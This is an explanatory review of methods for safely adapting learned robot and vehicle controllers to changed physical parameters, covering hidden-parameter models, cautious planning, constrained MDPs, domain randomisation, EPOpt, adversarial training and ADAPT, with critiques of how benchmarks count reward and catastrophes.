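# Safe adaptation of learned robot and vehicle controllers to changed physical parameters

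## What does it mean to adapt a controller safely when the body changes?

A learned controller is a rule for steering a vehicle or moving a robot that a computer has found by trial and error, usually in simulation, rather than one written by an engineer. In use, the controller may have to run a body that differs from every body it was trained on. The car may be wider, the pole longer or a limb heavier, or a joint may have lost power. Safe adaptation means adjusting the controller to the new body while it is in use, with few or no serious failures along the way. People do this routinely. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an experienced driver in an unfamiliar rental car. She does not know how hard it brakes, how it responds to the wheel or how wide it is, so she drives slowly, takes corners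 wide and watches how the car reacts until, within minutes, she can drive it normally.

She can do this because driving other cars has taught her which properties vary from car to car, and roughly by how much. The technical problem is to give a learned controller similar experience with many bodies beforehand, and a way to use that experience to be careful with a new one.

### States, actions and a hidden parameter

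Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves a behaviour by trying it and receiving a numerical score. Its standard formal model is the Markov decision process. The *state* $s$ describes the situation at one instant; for a simulated car, it might include the position, speed and steering angle. The *action* $a$ is what the controller commands next. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is the score for that step, such as a penalty that shrinks as the car nears its goal. The *dynamics* $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of reaching the next state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, since the outcome may depend partly on chance. A *policy*, here another word for a controller, maps states to actions. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one attempt at a corner. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total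 reward, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below one, makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

The mass of a limb and the friction of a road are implicit in $p$ rather than separate items in this list. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) makes such parameters explicit by writing the dynamics as $p(s' \mid s, a, z)$, where $z$ ($\theta$ in the paper's notation) stands for the few physical parameters that vary from one body to the next. The controller never receives the value of $z$. The paper's examples are bats of different weights, cups with different amounts of liquid, and cars that handle differently.

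The model assumes that each body is an ordinary Markov decision process once $z$ is fixed, so a controller that knew $z$ would face a standard problem. It also assumes that $z$ stays constant for the whole task and that the controller is told when a new body replaces the old one. These strong assumptions fit a switch to a rental car, but not a tyre that loses pressure halfway round a corner. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs Transferable Model-based RL in a Handful of Trials* (2020) extends the model so that the hidden parameter can change the reward as well as the dynamics. In *Learning What Matters* (2026), the hidden quantities are still physical parameters such as friction, and the controller gathers data that help to estimate them while it collects reward.

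Doshi-Velez and Konidaris also measured how much data from earlier bodies improves predictions about a new one. They varied the mass and length of a pole balanced on a cart, then predicted the motion of a pole for which they had 50 measurements. For the change in the pole's angular velocity, the mean squared error was $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ using those measurements alone. It fell to $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ when they added data from other poles and treated all the poles as identical, and to $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ when the model gave each pole its own hidden values. However, the test poles lay within the range of the earlier ones, and the best policy was the same across that range, because the cart should move left when the pole falls left, whatever the pole weighs.

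### What a changed parameter can do

Zhang and colleagues let $z$ determine both the dynamics and which states are catastrophic, meaning unacceptable, such as a car touching the road edge or a robot's head hitting the floor. These effects are separate.

A limb 0.5 metres long, with a mass of 1 kilogram spread evenly along it, sticks out horizontally from a joint. The motor applies an upward torque of 4 newton-metres. Gravity applies a downward torque of $1 \times 9.81 \times 0.25 \approx 2.5$ newton-metres, so the limb rises. If the mass doubles, gravity's torque increases to 4.9 newton-metres, and the same command lets the limb fall. The added mass has changed the result of the action without making any position more dangerous.

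Suppose a car drives parallel to the road edge with its centre 0.08 away from it, in the units of the driving simulator that Zhang and colleagues used. Their training cars were between 0.05 and 0.1 wide. A car of width 0.10 extends 0.05 to either side of its centre and clears the edge by 0.03. A car of width 0.20, the widest they tested, extends 0.10 and overlaps the edge by 0.02. A change in width can therefore make a safe position catastrophic, even if the car's actions have the same effects as before.

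A changed width is harder to detect than a changed mass. If the estimate of a limb's mass is wrong, every movement departs from what the model predicted. A change in width alone doesn't affect a car's position, speed or steering angle until the car touches something, which is too late. Many parameters affect both how the body moves and how much space it needs, which makes them easier to detect. In the driving simulator, for example, cars of different widths also follow different paths under the same commands, so their motion provides at least some evidence of their width.

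### Pretraining, then adaptation

Zhang and colleagues define *safety-critical adaptation* as a task in two phases. In pretraining, the controller runs in source environments, typically simulated, where safety is not a concern. The parameter $z$ varies between these environments. Reaching a catastrophic state may reduce reward, but it does not usually end the episode. In adaptation, the controller runs in a target environment with a new value of $z$, generally outside the range seen in pretraining (out of distribution). A catastrophic state in this phase ends the episode immediately.

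The one exception is a task where a robotic hand rotates two balls. Dropping a ball ends the episode in pretraining too, because the simulator would otherwise have to put the ball back into the hand in a sudden jump.

The aims are high reward, quick adaptation and few catastrophes, and the problem is interesting only when all three are required. A parked car avoids collisions but earns little reward, while a controller that is allowed to crash a thousand times will probably learn to drive the new car eventually. Zhang and colleagues count and compare catastrophes rather than setting a maximum number. In simulation, a catastrophe ends the episode and the next one begins with an undamaged car, so the consequences are milder than those of a real accident.

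In the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, Jesse Zhang, Brian Cheung, Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Dinesh Jayaraman called this problem "safe adaptation" and their method "risk-averse domain adaptation" (RADA). They asked whether a model trained on varied past experience can learn a task in a new situation while avoiding catastrophic failure, and they proposed choosing the action with the best predicted worst case. The only test the abstract mentions is driving with vehicles of different sizes. By the time they published the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2020, the setting had its present name and the method had become CARL (Cautious Adaptation in RL), which plans with a learned model and avoids predicted danger.

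Safe exploration from scratch is a related problem, but it is harder in one important respect because the controller has no earlier experience and must learn what is risky while learning the task in the same environment. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) collects theoretical results on how the lack of earlier experience affects the number of samples needed. Leaving safety aside, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy without a training phase takes on the order of $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Training on related tasks first reduces this to the order of $\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{D})/\varepsilon^2$, where $\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{D})$ measures the complexity of the task distribution and can be far smaller than $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$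 if the tasks are few or cluster tightly.

These results assume that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. A car twice as wide as any in pretraining breaks that assumption, so the saving is plausible but not proven for safety-critical adaptation. Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm makes the same assumption, and with high probability every policy it tries on the new task satisfies the safety constraint. It also needs a single policy that is safe, with some margin, on every task in the family. For cars on a wide road, driving slowly down the middle might be such a policy. Nobody can check in simulation whether such a policy is also safe for a body from outside the family.

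Another option is to train a single robust policy on many bodies and deploy it without adapting it further. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their setting closely follows domain randomisation, in which the designer trains a policy across simulators with varied properties and transfers it to a new environment. Unlike a fixed policy, however, their controller acts more cautiously after the transfer than it did in pretraining, and it keeps learning from what happens. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that the best policy for one task may violate the constraints of another. For example, a narrow car can take a tight line through a corner where a wide car would go over the edge, so a fixed policy that ignores width must either take the wider line in every car or go over the edge in some of them.

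Few methods have combined adaptation with safety. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes two largely separate lines of work: methods that adapt to changed dynamics typically have no explicit safety mechanism, and safe reinforcement learning often assumes that the dynamics stay the same.

### Putting a limit on failure

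The usual mathematical form for "few catastrophes" is the *constrained Markov decision process*. Each step carries a cost $c(s,a)$ alongside its reward, and the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward, $J_c$ the expected total cost and $d$ the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit, as in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025). Suppose the cost is 1 when the car touches the road edge and 0 otherwise, and the first touch ends the episode. With no discounting, the expected cost is then just the probability of a collision, and $d = 0.1$ permits one collision in ten drives on average. A constraint of this kind makes failure rare. It does not forbid it unless $d$ is zero.

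The constraint has to hold in the real target environment, which is harder to achieve. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates both reward and cost under the true dynamics, which are unknown. A policy can stay within the limit in every simulator and still exceed it in the actual car. Kwon and colleagues therefore add the hidden parameter to the constrained problem and limit the average cost per step over a long run. If an unsafe step has a cost of 1, a limit of 0.01 allows an average of one unsafe step in a hundred.

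Neither version quite matches safety-critical adaptation, because a limit on the policy that training finally produces says nothing about the crashes on the way there. Ni and Kamgarpour deal with this in their definition of safe exploration, which applies the limit to every policy in the learning sequence. Zhang and colleagues relate their own method to a constraint on planned states,

$$\sum_i P(s_i \in \text{catastrophic set}) \le K.$$

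The sum of the catastrophe probabilities of the planned states is never smaller than the probability of reaching at least one catastrophic state. If three planned states have risks of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, the chance of any catastrophe among them is at most 0.10. The planner subtracts a penalty proportional to this sum from the predicted reward instead of enforcing a hard limit, so the protection depends on the accuracy of the predicted probabilities.

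### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model's predictions for an unfamiliar body can be uncertain because the system has inherent randomness, such as observation noise, or because the model has too little data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) calls the first kind *aleatoric* uncertainty and the second *epistemic* uncertainty, which should vanish with infinite data. The distinction matters for a cautious controller because experience with the new body can reduce only the epistemic part.

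Whether more data can explain the variation in an outcome depends on which variables are recorded. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of predicting how far cars travel on a highway in a given time. Without the cars' speeds, no amount of data can explain why the distances vary, but more data can help explain it once speed is recorded.

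A hidden physical parameter has the same effect as the unrecorded speed. Suppose half the limbs in pretraining weigh 1 kilogram and half weigh 2. In the pooled data, the 4 newton-metre torque from the earlier example raises the limb half the time and lets it fall half the time, and more pooled trials would not change these odds. The target environment has one limb with one mass, so a single push is almost enough to identify which mass it has. Zhang and colleagues class this uncertainty as epistemic. That classification is useful during adaptation, when data accumulate from a single body, but a network trained on the pooled data could equally represent the spread in outcomes as noise.

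The common tool for separating the two is an *ensemble*, several models that learn the same prediction, often from differently resampled copies of the same data. Their predictions diverge far from the data, so their disagreement is read as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. However, *Biased Dreams* (2026) notes that agreement indicates a reliable model only if the models have enough capacity to represent the environment. Agreement can also mislead when the body is unfamiliar. The models' input contains the car's position and speed but not its width, so a very wide car at an ordinary position and speed produces a familiar input, and the models may all agree on a wrong prediction.

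## Which tasks are used to test it, and how are safety and performance counted?

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested safety-critical adaptation on four simulated tasks, including the one with the wide car. They varied one hidden physical parameter in each task. The numerical pretraining ranges below include the lower bound but not the upper bound.

| Task | What varies | Pretraining | Tests | Catastrophic state |
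|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Pole length | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | Pole falls below the cart, or cart runs off the rail |
| Duckietown right turn | Car width | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.075, 0.1, 0.125, 0.15, 0.175, 0.20 | Car touches a road boundary |
| Half-Cheetah | Which joint is disabled | A random joint in each environment | A joint in the front foot, never disabled in pretraining | Head touches the floor |
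| Baoding balls | Size of both balls | 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.0255, 0.0265, 0.0275, 0.0280, 0.0285, 0.029 | Hand drops either ball |

In CartPole, a cart slides along a rail to keep a hinged pole upright. When a uniform pole of length $L$ leans at an angle $\varphi$ from the vertical, gravity tips it further with an angular acceleration of $\frac{3g}{2L}\sin\varphi$. A cart that accelerates at a rate $a$ in the direction of the lean rights it with $\frac{3a}{2L}\cos\varphi$. Both terms are inversely proportional to $L$, so at the same angle, gravity gives a pole of length 2.5 about a third of the angular acceleration it gives one of length 0.8. The controller therefore has more time to respond with the longer pole, but the cart also needs longer to right it and uses more rail.

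In the Duckietown task, named after a driving simulator, a car turns right at a corner to reach a fixed goal. The controller observes the car's coordinates, velocity and steering angle, and sets the velocity and steering angle. The reward at each step is minus the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal, with a bonus of 100 for arriving. A tight turn gives a higher reward because it shortens the trip, but it takes the car close to the road edge.

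Half-Cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner. The 2020 experiments disabled one of its joints rather than making a limb heavier, so it is hard to say how unfamiliar the test body is. A pole can be three times as long as any in pretraining, but no such number relates a disabled front foot to the joints disabled in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues also tested only this one unfamiliar cheetah, compared with five unfamiliar pole lengths.

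In the Baoding task, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) rotates two balls in its palm for a fixed time. The largest test balls are only 7 per cent bigger than the largest in pretraining, while the widest test car is twice the familiar width. However, the pretraining range for the balls is also very narrow. The largest ball and the widest car both lie above their pretraining ranges by twice the size of the range, and the longest pole lies above its range by 4.25 times the size of the range. "Out of distribution" therefore covers quite different amounts of change, and how the tasks rank depends on how that change is measured.

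### Lost power, changed mass and several changes at once

*MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adapts the CartPole and cheetah tasks and adds a four-legged robot, the ant. In Ant-Disabled, one joint receives no motor torque, and the robot violates the safety constraint when its torso hits the floor. The CartPole test is easier than the 2020 version because pretraining uses the same pole lengths but the only test pole has length 1. In two further tasks, the controller must steer past walls to a goal. The next position is given by $s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise. The matrices $A$ and $B$ change between environments, so the same command can move the controller a different distance or in a different direction.

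Luo and colleagues also tested partial power loss. Every cheetah in pretraining had a completely dead joint, while in the test certain joints kept 50 to 95 per cent of their maximum power. They present this as a larger departure from pretraining than another dead joint. It is a different kind of fault, but a joint at 95 per cent is nearly healthy, so the new body may be easier to control even though it differs more from the earlier ones.

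Kwon and colleagues change gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction together. They use Safe-Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a simple robot, Point or Car, must reach a goal, press buttons, push an object or drive in a circle while avoiding hazards or staying within bounds. They draw each parameter from 0.3–1.7 in training, and from 0.15–0.3 and 1.7–2.5 in the out-of-distribution tests. These numbers are presumably multiples of the default values, since the same ranges apply to quantities as different as gravity and friction.

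The upper test interval is 0.8 wide and the lower one only 0.15. If the draws are uniform over both, about 84 per cent of them land in the upper interval, so the tests mostly involve stronger gravity, heavier bodies and more friction. Kwon and colleagues also add obstacles in these tests. This makes the tests harder, but a rise in unsafe steps could then come from either the unfamiliar physics or the added obstacles.

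Body mass also varies in CARL (Context Adaptive Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark library that *Contextualize Me* (2022) introduces for studying how well controllers generalise. In the library, "context" means physical parameters, including torso mass, joint stiffness, friction, gravity and actuator strength. The library is unrelated to the cautious planning method of 2020, also called CARL, with which Luo and colleagues compare their results.

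The research group AutoML lists joint strength and torso mass among the properties that users can edit in the library's walking robots, which run in the Brax physics simulator. For CartPole, AutoML's *CARL Classic Control Environments* gives these defaults and bounds:

| CartPole parameter | Default | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole length | 0.5 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Pole mass | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
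| Cart mass | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 |

The software accepts values for each parameter from a tenth of its default to ten times its default, but this does not show that anyone has trained or tested a controller across that range. According to AutoML's *CARL*, the user can either add the parameters to the state or hide them. Hiding them gives the controller the same problem as in safety-critical adaptation, but a user studying safety would still have to decide which states count as catastrophic.

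A heavier torso is also a different fault from a heavier limb, because it loads every leg that supports it, whereas a heavier limb swings differently. The published tests of robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains a policy against a second agent that applies disturbances, also vary mass and friction over a range of values.

Some parameter values may make a task impossible. *Contextualize Me* mentions the extreme case of negative gravity, under which the body flies upwards and never reaches its goal. The long poles in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 tests may also be impossible to balance. At lengths of 1.5 and more, nearly every method failed in every adaptation episode. Zhang and colleagues did not include a controller trained directly on those lengths, which would have shown whether the rail is long enough to balance such a pole, so the failures could be due to the controllers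 or the task.

### Reward: the best episode so far

Zhang and colleagues score performance by "average maximum reward". They repeat each experiment with ten random seeds, meaning ten different random starting points for the training, and take

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\ \max_{1\le j\le t} R_{k,j},$$

where $R_{k,j}$ is the total reward in adaptation episode $j$ with seed $k$, and $t$ is the number of episodes so far. A controller that crashes nine times and drives perfectly once gets the same score as one that drives perfectly ten times. For someone choosing a controller to put in a real car, this is a serious omission.

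The score also can't fall as adaptation goes on, because a worse episode never replaces a better one. It can rise even when the controller learns nothing. Suppose a controller has a 10% chance of earning 100 in each episode, independent of the others, and otherwise earns 0. Its expected score rises from 10 after one episode to $100 \times (1 - 0.9^{10}) \approx 65$ after ten, which would look like rapid adaptation on a graph.

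A caption in the appendix describes a slightly different calculation, in which Zhang and colleagues average the reward over several runs at each evaluation step before taking the maximum. Averaging reduces the problem, but with five runs at each of six steps, the score of the same unchanging controller would still climb from 10 to about 28. A plain average of each episode's reward would not climb, and it would also show if the controller got worse.

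How well the reward reflects safety depends on the task. In CartPole, the controller earns more the longer it keeps the pole up, so a low reward usually means the pole fell early. In the driving task, the car receives a negative reward at each step before it arrives, and a collision ends the episode. Suppose one car crashes after 5 steps at a distance of 2 from the goal, and another drives slowly for 100 steps at an average distance of 1 without arriving. By the distance formula alone, the crashed car scores −10 and the slow car −100. Unless there is a large enough separate penalty for crashing, maximizing the reward would favour the crash.

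### Catastrophes: at most one per episode

For safety, Zhang and colleagues report the cumulative number of catastrophes during adaptation. This count is easy to understand and closer to what the machine's owner cares about than any reward. But a catastrophe ends the episode, so each episode adds at most one to the total, whether the pole falls at step 10 or step 190. Once every episode fails, all controllers have the same count. This happened with the longest poles, where only the rewards showed that some controllers kept the pole up longer. Recording the time of each failure would have shown this directly.

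A controller can also have a low count because it hardly does anything. Luo and colleagues likewise end the episode at a violation and plot cumulative violations beside learning curves. They found that CARL mostly respected the constraints with the disabled cheetah and ant because it made little progress on the task. The count is therefore informative only alongside the reward, preferably the reward from the same episodes. Reporting the best reward from one episode with the total failures from all of them can make a controller look both skilled and fairly safe, even if it was never both at the same time.

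The number of runs behind a total also matters. The main text of the 2020 paper gives 10 adaptation episodes for CartPole, Duckietown and Half-Cheetah, with one run each, which allows at most 10 catastrophes. The appendix caption gives a maximum of 30 for CartPole and Duckietown, from 6 evaluation steps (one before adaptation and five during it) with 5 runs at each. Zhang and colleagues do not reconcile the two. Eight catastrophes could mean 80% of runs or about 27%, so a fraction of runs is safer to compare than a total.

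If the five runs at each step are separate from the runs that supply training data, the count measures how often a partly adapted controller would fail in a trial, rather than how much damage the machine sustained while it was learning.

The Baoding task has a similar mismatch, but the paper's settings suggest an explanation. The main text gives 15 adaptation episodes of 35 runs, or 525 in all, while the caption gives a maximum of 450 catastrophes. In pretraining, each round of 35 runs had 30 under the controller and 5 with random actions. If adaptation used the same split, the controller made $15 \times 30 = 450$ runs, and the count excludes the 75 random ones. Random hand movements are likely to drop an unfamiliar pair of balls, so those runs would matter on a physical hand.

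Luo and colleagues leave a larger amount of risky experience out of their published totals, though they are open about where it comes from. Before the learning that those totals cover, their method receives a small set of data recorded on the test body under a random policy. The set has 40,000 steps for each body, of which about 2,400 violate the constraint for the cheetah and about 11,200 for the ant. Recording continued after each violation, so one long fall may account for many of these steps. Luo and colleagues have in mind accident logs from earlier deployments, which would give the new learner this data without causing more accidents. If the body has only just changed, as when a joint loses power in use, no such logs exist, and collecting the data means causing the accidents.

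### Cost per time step

Kwon and colleagues limit the average cost per step and report it as a *cost rate*. For the two falling poles, one failure in 10 steps is a cost rate of 10 per cent, and one in 190 steps is about 0.5 per cent. The cost rate therefore still distinguishes between controllers when every episode ends in failure.

When a task continues after a violation, the cost rate alone doesn't show how many separate catastrophes occurred. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 1 per cent means ten unsafe steps, which might be ten collisions or one contact that lasts for ten steps. The rate also falls if the robot spends a long time standing somewhere safe. Even a low rate can mean that most episodes contain a violation. If violations occurred independently with a probability of 0.1 per cent at each step, 63 per cent of 1,000-step episodes would contain at least one. Real violations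 tend to cluster, which would lower that figure.

These measures can establish that failure is very rare only if the number of runs is large. A controller that completes ten independent episodes without a catastrophe could still have a true failure rate as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Kwon and colleagues evaluate each trained policy over 100 episodes, but even 100 episodes without a catastrophe would be compatible with a failure rate of about 3 per cent. Their averages also use only three random seeds, compared with five for Luo and colleagues and ten for Zhang and colleagues. Running more episodes with the same trained policy does not show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

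## Can training against disturbances make adaptation unnecessary?

The surest way to prevent failures during adaptation is to deploy a policy that does not need to adapt. If one fixed policy could control the machine after any likely physical change, the machine would never have to take risky actions to collect data on the change. Engineers could also test the exact policy they would deploy. If a joint lost power, the policy would be ready immediately, whereas a controller that learns would need at least some data from the changed machine.

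### Training on many bodies

Domain randomisation is the simplest way to train such a policy. The simulator regularly draws new physical parameters $z$ from a distribution $P$ chosen by the designer, runs the policy on that body and uses the reward to improve it. Training looks for the policy with the best average over all the bodies,

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\,[J(\pi, z)],$$

where $J(\pi,z)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ on body $z$.

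Varying physical parameters during training can help even when the range is narrow. *GzDRL* (2026) trained a simulated drone to balance a pole while varying the mass, inertia and motor response times by up to 10 per cent either way. Over 1,000 test episodes with similar variation, the resulting policy earned an average reward of 643, compared with 440 for a policy trained on fixed values.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) measures how often an automatic override has to take control from the policy, which is closer to a measure of safety. With a pendulum at 0.7 times its normal mass, the override was active 30 per cent of the time after ordinary training and never after training on masses from 0.6 to 1.4 times normal. On CartPole, the figure fell from 13.9 to 0.16 per cent. Varied training made almost no difference for a drone, because the ordinary policy already coped. All these tests were within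 the training range, so the results don't show what happens beyond it.

A policy can also have a high average score and still fail on some bodies. A policy that scores 3,500 on nine bodies and zero on the tenth averages 3,150, so under this training it would rank above a policy that scores 3,000 on all ten.

### Training on the worst cases

EPOpt (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trains the policy on the bodies where it performs worst. Its objective is the average reward over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of bodies, called conditional value at risk. (The planning method CARL later applied a similar idea to its predictions.) In each round, the simulator draws 240 bodies and runs one episode on each. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, EPOpt updates the policy using only the 24 episodes with the lowest rewards. Learning was unstable when training used only bad episodes from the start, probably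 because they included too few examples of success. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used every episode for the first 100 rounds and only the worst ones for the next 100.

They tested the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Policies trained at a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over when the mass was even slightly different. A policy trained with EPOpt on masses with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5 hopped well at almost every mass they tried. In a larger experiment they varied torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia together, and then tested each policy across a grid of these parameters:

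| Trained on | Mean reward | Median | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average body | 1,710 | 1,323 | 414 |
| All sampled episodes | 3,224 | 3,461 | 1,354 |
| Worst 10% of episodes | 3,063 | 3,286 | 2,848 |
| Worst 5% of episodes | 2,889 | 2,939 | 2,633 |

According to Rajeswaran and colleagues, a reward above 2,500 roughly means that the robot hopped for the whole episode without falling. By that standard, the policy trained on all episodes failed in more than a quarter of the tests, since its 25th-percentile reward was 1,928. The policy trained on the worst 10 per cent of episodes failed in fewer than a tenth of the tests, and its mean reward was only 5 per cent lower. Training on the worst 5 per cent lowered the mean further without clearly improving safety.

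Varying some physical parameters during training also made the policy more robust to changes in one that stayed fixed. When every training body had a torso mass of 6 and only the other three parameters varied, the policy still tolerated a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass varied too.

Rajeswaran and colleagues did not claim that this removes the need to adapt. When they placed the target body far outside the training distribution, they used data from that body to shift the distribution towards it, then retrained the policy in simulation. The policy's reward passed 2,500 after five episodes on the target body. By the same standard, the robot probably fell in some of those five episodes.

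### Training against an adversary

A simulator can vary only the parameters its designer has thought of. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) considered it infeasible to list every way a real machine might differ from its simulation. Their method, RARL, represents the differences as forces. A second policy, the adversary, pushes on the body and learns which pushes do the most harm.

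At each step, the controller $\mu$ and the adversary $\nu$ both observe the state $s_t$. The controller chooses a motor command $a^1_t$ and the adversary a force $a^2_t$, and the next state depends on both. The controller receives the reward $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$, which makes the game zero-sum. The controller's problem is

$$\max_\mu \min_\nu \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\Big].$$

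Solving this game exactly would take too much computation, so RARL alternates between the players:

1. Start both policies with random parameters.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run episodes and improve the controller.
3. Hold the controller fixed, run new episodes and improve the adversary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The adversary has to keep learning because the controller could otherwise become good at resisting one particular pattern of pushes. Its forces act at points that the designer chooses:

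| Simulated body | Where the adversary pushes | What changed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Centre of the pole | Pole mass |
| Half-Cheetah | Torso and both feet | Torso mass, friction |
| Hopper | Foot | Torso mass, friction |
| Walker2D, a two-legged walker | Both feet | Torso mass, friction |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | Neither |

The learned pushes make physical sense. When the cart is still and the pole leans, the adversary pushes the pole further over. When Hopper's foot is on the ground, the adversary pushes upward, which reduces the foot's grip much as a slippery floor would.

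Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task from different random starting points. The comparison policies used the same learning algorithm, TRPO, without an adversary. During training, each body kept its standard mass, for example 6.36 for the cheetah and 3.53 for Hopper. When the mass or friction changed in the tests, the RARL policies generally received higher rewards than the comparison policies. On Hopper and the cheetah, they also did so for most combinations of changed mass and friction. The paper presents these results only as graphs.

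"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) reports scores for the unchanged bodies. The best RARL policy scored 5,444 on the cheetah, against 5,093 without an adversary, and 5,854 against 5,418 on the walker. It was slightly behind on Hopper (3,590 against 3,614) and the swimmer (354 against 358), and the two tied on the pole. Training against an adversary therefore reduced performance on a normal body only slightly, if at all. However, the comparison policies had trained on one body with no disturbances. The experiments show that training against an adversary is better than no preparation, but not that it is better than domain randomisation or EPOpt.

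The designer also has to limit the adversary's strength. A weak adversary teaches the controller little, while one that is too strong makes the task impossible and learning unstable. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary can also learn faster than the controller, with the same effect. To address this, it scores the game by the accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared size of the pushes, so the adversary gains nothing by only pushing harder. A push of size 1 that causes a cost of 10 scores higher than a push of size 2 that causes a cost of 20, because $10/1 > 20/4$.

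### What a force can stand in for

The idea behind RARL holds exactly for some changes to a body. Take a limb of mass $m$ that a motor lifts straight up with force $F$. If the limb carries an extra mass $\Delta m$, its acceleration $a$ satisfies $(m+\Delta m)a = F - (m+\Delta m)g$, which rearranges to

$$ma = F - mg - \Delta m\,(g+a).$$

A limb with added mass $\Delta m$ and upward acceleration $a$ moves exactly as the original limb would under an additional downward push of $\Delta m\,(g+a)$. For an extra 0.5 kg accelerating upward at 4 m/s², that push is $0.5 \times (9.8+4) = 6.9$ newtons. An adversary limited to 5 newtons can't produce it, so training against that adversary does not cover this movement. At the same acceleration, a 5-newton push is equivalent to only about 0.36 kg of added mass. It is enough for the full 0.5 kg only if the limb accelerates upward at no more than 0.2 m/s²,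 so the training may cover the same added mass in slow movements but not in fast ones.

The push also has to act in the right place. Forces on the cheetah's torso and feet can't exactly reproduce a weight on its thigh. To imitate a joint without power, an adversary would have to cancel the motor's torque at that joint, so it would need to be as strong as the motor. A policy may still cope with changes that its training did not cover, as the Hopper policy did with masses that EPOpt never varied, but this has to be tested case by case.

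A force cannot simulate a wider car, because a push changes where the car goes but not which positions are safe. Pushes might still teach the policy to keep its distance from the road edge. If the adversary could push a car 0.05 sideways before the policy corrected its course, the policy would learn to leave at least that much room. A car 0.10 wider, which extends 0.05 further on each side, would then just fit if nothing pushed it. But that margin depends on how hard the adversary pushed during training, not on the width of the next car. Domain randomisation can vary the width directly, though only up to the widest car the designer included. When Zhang and colleagues trained RARL on the driving task, the adversary disturbed the motor torques, and RARL did worse than CARL on the widest cars even with twenty times as much pretraining.

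### Following a simulated plan

Harrison, Garg and colleagues (2017), in *ADAPT*, leave the policy as it is and add a second controller to correct its course. The policy first runs in the simulator and produces a planned path of states $\bar{s}_t$ and actions $\bar{a}_t$. On the target body, the second controller repeatedly looks $N$ steps ahead and chooses actions that minimise

$$\sum_{k=t}^{t+N} (s_k-\bar{s}_k)^\top Q\,(s_k-\bar{s}_k) + (a_k-\bar{a}_k)^\top R\,(a_k-\bar{a}_k).$$

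The matrices $Q$ and $R$ set how heavily departures from the planned states and actions count. In model predictive control, the controller carries out the first planned action, observes the result and plans again. It reacts when the new body departs from the plan, but it learns nothing about that body.

The method guarantees that the body never leaves a region around the planned path, called a tube, if some technical conditions and two assumptions about errors hold. The target must behave like the simulator plus a disturbance, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t,a_t) + w_t$, where $w_t$ always stays within a bounded set $\mathcal{W}$. The error of the second controller's own model must also stay within a bounded set $\mathcal{D}$. Under the same conditions, the reward lost over $T$ steps is at most $c\,T\sqrt{\lVert\mathcal{W}+\mathcal{D}\rVert}$ for some constant $c$, where $\lVert\mathcal{W}+\mathcal{D}\rVert$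 is the largest possible combined error. If that error is four times as large, this bound on the loss doubles.

A heavier limb can satisfy the assumption, because a motor with limited force can cause only a limited error. But the motor also needs force to spare. A 1 kg limb needs 13.8 newtons to accelerate upward at 4 m/s², and 20.7 with an extra 0.5 kg. If the motor can supply only 18, no correction will keep the limb on its path. Harrison and colleagues deal with this by training the policy with tighter limits on its actions where necessary, which gives up some performance in advance. The theory also requires smooth dynamics and a reward that changes gradually, which excludes feet striking the ground and a bonus on arrival like the one in the driving task.

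Harrison and colleagues describe the method as "provably safe", but their proof does not give the tube's dimensions in space, and they acknowledge that it can't directly guarantee obstacle avoidance. Even perfect tracking doesn't help a wider car if the planned path passes too close to the edge.

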